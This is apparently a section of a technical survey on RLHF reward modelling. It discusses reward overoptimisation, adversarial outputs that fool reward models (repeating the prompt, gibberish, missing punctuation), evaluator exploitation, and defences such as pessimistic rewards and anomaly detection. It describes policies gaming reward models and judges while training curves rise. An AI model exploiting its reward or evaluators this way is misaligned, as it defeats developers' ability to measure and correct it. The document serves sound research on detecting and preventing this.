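None of these papers trains a large preference reward model on a value-equivalence loss. The covariance formula makes a simulated test practical. One could sample several outputs per prompt from the current policy, score them with a gold reward model, and update the learned reward model along the resulting gradient. A fair comparison would include Bradley–Terry training on pairs of the same outputs and, because gold scores carry more information than preference labels, ordinary regression on the same scores.

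## What reward modelling lacks that control has

Control researchers can compare a decision-aware loss with maximum likelihood because their simulators return a reward that doesn't have to be learned. In language model experiments, a gold reward model can stand in for this reward, but a developer training a real chatbot has no equivalent. For this reason, Lambert and Calandra expect that many of the remedies used in control will not carry over directly. They also raise the possibility that human preferences have no formal objective, in which case the outer loss would be undefined, in addition to there being no data to compute it.

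### Substitutes for the true reward

An outer gradient requires true rewards, and fresh human labels are the most direct substitute. Lambert and Calandra describe how developers retrain reward models on data from a deployed chatbot's users. They note that this creates a second feedback loop, because each policy influences the data used to train the next policy's reward model. Wolf and colleagues simulated repeated labelling with a gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but in later rounds it stayed positive even at that distance. New labels therefore repair much of the damage. But they show only which of two outputs is preferred, so they can't correct the score of the confident answers that are, in rare cases, disastrous.

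Automatic checks come closest to the reward that a simulator provides. But where a check exists, a learned reward adds less, as with DERL in mathematics. A reward model that does well on checkable tasks may also be wrong on tasks that have no check.

Gold reward models make experiments repeatable, but they hide any error they share with the learned reward. The gold evaluator in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes on stories written by people. This agreement doesn't establish how well it judges stories by a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a similar evaluator.

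### Measurements of overoptimisation

In the standard experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained small reward models on labels from a larger gold one and then optimised against the small ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size is meant to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any reward model to capture. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem without removing it.

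Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which every output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a KL budget $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons can improve on the reference policy by at most

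$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because moving a distribution by $K$ can raise the mean of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ on average. If $p$ is 1, the second limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as many labels thus raises the ceiling by less than 40%, and justifies raising the KL budget only from about 8 to about 15.

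The bound holds however one uses the labels, so within this model a decision-aware loss can't beat it. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a simple scoring rule that come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound, which leaves limited room for a better loss. The model makes two strong assumptions, though. It treats rewards as independent, so a label on one output gives no information about similar outputs, whereas real reward models generalise. It also requires the developer to choose the pairs before learning anything about their rewards, which rules out labelling the outputs of a policy already improved using earlier labels.

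The same square-root-of-log shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, learned reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used best-of-N selection and direct reweighting of outputs, so they don't show how a policy trained by gradient steps would behave.

The October 2026 study of generative reward models does train policies. Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters compared pairs of stories from the current policy, and the policy learned from each verdict through DPO. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator had labelled the judges' training data, and it also gave the policies Elo ratings.

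Reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than verdict-only judges at every size, but policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those policies also declined less, losing an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. A 130-point loss means the peak version would beat the final one about 68% of the time. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. A policy trained with the same judge model before it had been trained to judge was at 542 at the same point in training.

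Larger policies peaked sooner when trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130, although the largest also reached the highest peak. This fits NVIDIA's experience that stronger policies exploit a reward model more readily. However, letting the policy move further from its reference model did no harm in these runs. Under a verdict-only judge, reducing DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to over 1,100.

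The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence for the declines. The gold evaluator was a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen3 judge compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only outputs in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

Written criteria don't prevent the pattern either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical benchmark around step 240. By step 600, its benchmark score had fallen, while its score on the training criterion had risen to 72%. In science, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

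### Overoptimising the evaluator

An outer loop that trains the reward model needs an evaluator, and the policy may exploit the evaluator instead of the reward model. Suppose a strong judge's score $e(x,y)$ replaces the true reward in the outer gradient. The gradient vanishes once the learned reward equals $e$ up to a constant for each prompt. If the reward model can represent $e$, a perfect outer loop leads to the same policy as training against the judge directly, including any gains from exploiting the judge's errors.

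One option is to rely less on the evaluator by using it only to pick from a short list of reward models. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 13 equally good reward models, and the evaluation errors are independent and normal, the winner's evaluation will be too high by 1.7 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 candidates, the figure is 3.2. An outer gradient that adjusts billions of parameters can fit the evaluator's errors far more closely than either selection can. Picking from a short list is therefore safer, but it improves the reward model less.

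Another reply is to keep a second evaluator out of the training loop, which works only if its mistakes differ from the reward model's. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, produced bad outputs that a leading reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored highly. People agreed in 83% of cases that the reward model had preferred the worse output. DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 71%, and Llama 405B in only 24%. Used as the second evaluator, Llama 405B would have missed most of the errors that people noticed.

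An evaluator that reads one prompt's outputs at a time cannot detect some failures. In the creative-writing experiments, one policy with a high gold rating opened 94% of its stories with the same line, a pattern that a reader cannot see from a single pair of stories.

### Errors that no trial exposes

A robot with a bad dynamics model falls over, and the fall goes into the data for the next refit, whereas a bad reward model produces a rising training curve that hides the failure. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning earned a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. Over the second half of training it averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. The proxy was deliberately crude, so the experiment illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how common it is. But reward models also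 pick up such features by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Control has less of an advantage over reward modelling than it seems. A trial tests the dynamics model but not the designer's reward, so a robot with a badly specified reward will still look successful when measured by that reward. In offline learning, the learner can't run new trials.

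Developers can also catch some errors without knowing the true reward. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model's internal representation to keep as little information as possible beyond what it needs to predict the labels. In that representation, the outputs that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward lay far from the starting policy's outputs, across four language models and 15 datasets. The method flags an output if less than 1% of ordinary outputs would be expected to lie as far away, with distance scaled by the normal spread in each direction. A growing share of flagged outputs is a signal to stop training.

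The method detects unusual outputs rather than bad ones, so it may flag a policy that finds a better way to answer and miss one that exaggerates an ordinary habit. Still, it needs no new labels, and it would give a developer a reason to check outputs when the reward curve shows no sign of a problem.

### Reuse, selection and auditing

Developers reuse reward models to train the next policy, choose among samples, and check a finished system. A reward model fitted to one policy is poorly suited to such reuse, much as MuZero's model is inaccurate for unfamiliar policies. In the earlier answer-length example, the best fit for the later policy favoured shorter answers. Applying that score to the starting policy, which writes mostly short and medium answers, would lower the true reward. Best-of-N selection with the same score would pick a short answer whenever one was available.

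Auditing also becomes harder if the developer has deliberately underrated mediocre outputs so that training doesn't stall. An auditor wants a low score to mean a bad output, but these scores mix a judgement of quality with an adjustment made for training, and nobody can separate the two by reading the scores.

Ordinary reward models also give auditors little security. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They trained a policy to write outputs that the target scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the resulting errors. One target gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so an auditor has to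 search each model separately.

The sensible response is to keep two reward models, one tuned to the current policy and a general one for everything else. This requires some extra storage and labelling, but the developer can treat it as a warning when the two models begin to score the policy's outputs differently.

### Rewards that are easy to learn from

An outer loop that optimizes for quick improvement can succeed too easily, either by inflating the reward model's scores, which weakens the KL penalty, or by rewarding what the policy already does fairly well.

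The second temptation is more serious, as shown by the earlier policy that stalled because it was 50 times more likely to write a mediocre output than the best one. If the bad outputs are treated as a single output, giving one point to only the mediocre output raises the true reward about 1,900 times as fast at the start of tabular policy-gradient training as giving one point to only the best. An outer loop that optimized only one step ahead would therefore always reward the mediocre output, and the policy would never learn to write the best one.

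The developer can easily fix the scale by normalising the scores, or by comparing reward models at equal KL divergence instead of equal training time. The short-sightedness goes away only if the policy trains for long enough before each outer-loop update, which takes a lot of compute.

### Instability and cost

When the policy and the reward model learn together, updates to each change the other's learning problem. Control has the same difficulty, as VaGraM's instability on Ant showed, but a simulated control trial takes much less compute than a language-model run. Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and policy took 224 A100 GPU-hours, while two rounds of adversarial training took 672.

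Most workable methods therefore couple the reward model and the policy less tightly. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model only once per long round. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inner policy training with best-of-64 selection. The selection changes whenever the reward model does, so there is no half-trained policy to destabilise the process. Neither method follows the full outer gradient or needs the true reward.

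### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

RAMBO protects a robot by predicting bad outcomes wherever it lacks data. A reward model can do the same by giving unfamiliar outputs low scores. A 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, supports this approach. It shows that a policy trained on an ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the data cover good behaviour.

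One needs some measure of uncertainty to decide how low to go. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a whole distribution $p$ of possible rewards for an output, and derive the pessimistic score

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_{r\sim p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The pessimistic score is close to the mean when $\beta$ is very large and close to the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. For large but finite $\beta$, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. These correspond to three existing ways of combining the scores of an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. Suppose three reward models score a familiar output at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one at 3, 2 and −2. Both outputs average 1, but with $\beta$ at 1 the familiar output's pessimistic score is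 1.00 and the unfamiliar one's is −0.93.

This deliberately departs from value equivalence, which requires the average true reward. In the example of confident answers, the value-equivalent score is −1.2, but the pessimistic score with $\beta$ at 1 is −8.4. The resulting policy almost never answers confidently, so it gets a higher true reward (0 instead of −0.28). But it does worse on the KL-regularised objective (−0.69 instead of −0.43) because it drops half of the reference policy's behaviour.

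Xu and colleagues build pessimism into training. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{r}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]+\lambda\,\mathcal L(r)$$

where $\pi_r$ is best-of-64 selection with the current scores and $\mathcal L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The first term lowers the scores of whatever selection picks. The labels resist this where there are any, which is exactly how RAMBO works. Xu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged how often its summaries beat the human ones:

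| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not, even though its policy moved far from the reference (a KL divergence of 114, against 11.6 with the penalty). But the best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a penalty. The gain was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews positively, where 98.3% of continuations were positive, compared with 95.0% for DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection with the pessimistic reward does about as well as selection with any other reward whose choices the data cover. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, and it doesn't apply to the policies in the table.

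Bukharin and colleagues turn their attacks into training data. They add about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary output as the preferred one and an adversarial output as the rejected one, and train a new reward model from scratch. The pairs need no human labelling. Policies trained with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the original. Their best performance rose only a little, as with PET, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer comparing the two reward models on that benchmark could not have predicted how differently they would behave in training.

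In their measurements, disagreement between reward models was much more informative on adversarial outputs, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.70, than on the starting policy's outputs, where it was only −0.05. Penalising disagreement everywhere would therefore mostly add noise to ordinary comparisons, so it makes more sense to look for the extreme cases.

For best-of-N selection, a penalty can work without retraining the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs, and treat its prediction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 samples per question. The table gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, then the accuracy at 512:

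| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty largely prevents the decline on GSM8K, the only one of the three sets used to train the small network. On the two harder sets, combining the reward model with familiarity gives worse results than familiarity alone. Yu and colleagues' examples suggest that part of the gain comes from formatting, since familiar outputs follow the required answer format and verbose wrong ones often don't. Preferring familiar outputs works well when the typical answer is well formed and often right, but it would work poorly on a task that calls for something the policy seldom writes.

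*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) instead corrects the scores after the reward model is trained. It adds a network, less than 3% of the reward model's size, that learns which scores are plausible for a given internal representation and adjusts implausible ones. Average performance on a reward-model benchmark rose from 42.7% to 46.0%, while three kinds of ensemble scored slightly below the original model. In policy training, the correction delayed exploitation of the reward model. Lochab and Zhang discard the quarter of pairs on which the original model's scores contradict the labels, then train the added network on the remaining scores. The network can therefore smooth out errors, but it adds no new evidence about what people want.

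All these methods rely on bad outputs looking unfamiliar or making reward models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any output that every reward model overrates. The confident answers are one example. They make up half of the reference policy's outputs, so they look familiar, and with enough labels every member of an ensemble would give them the same wrong score of 0.34.
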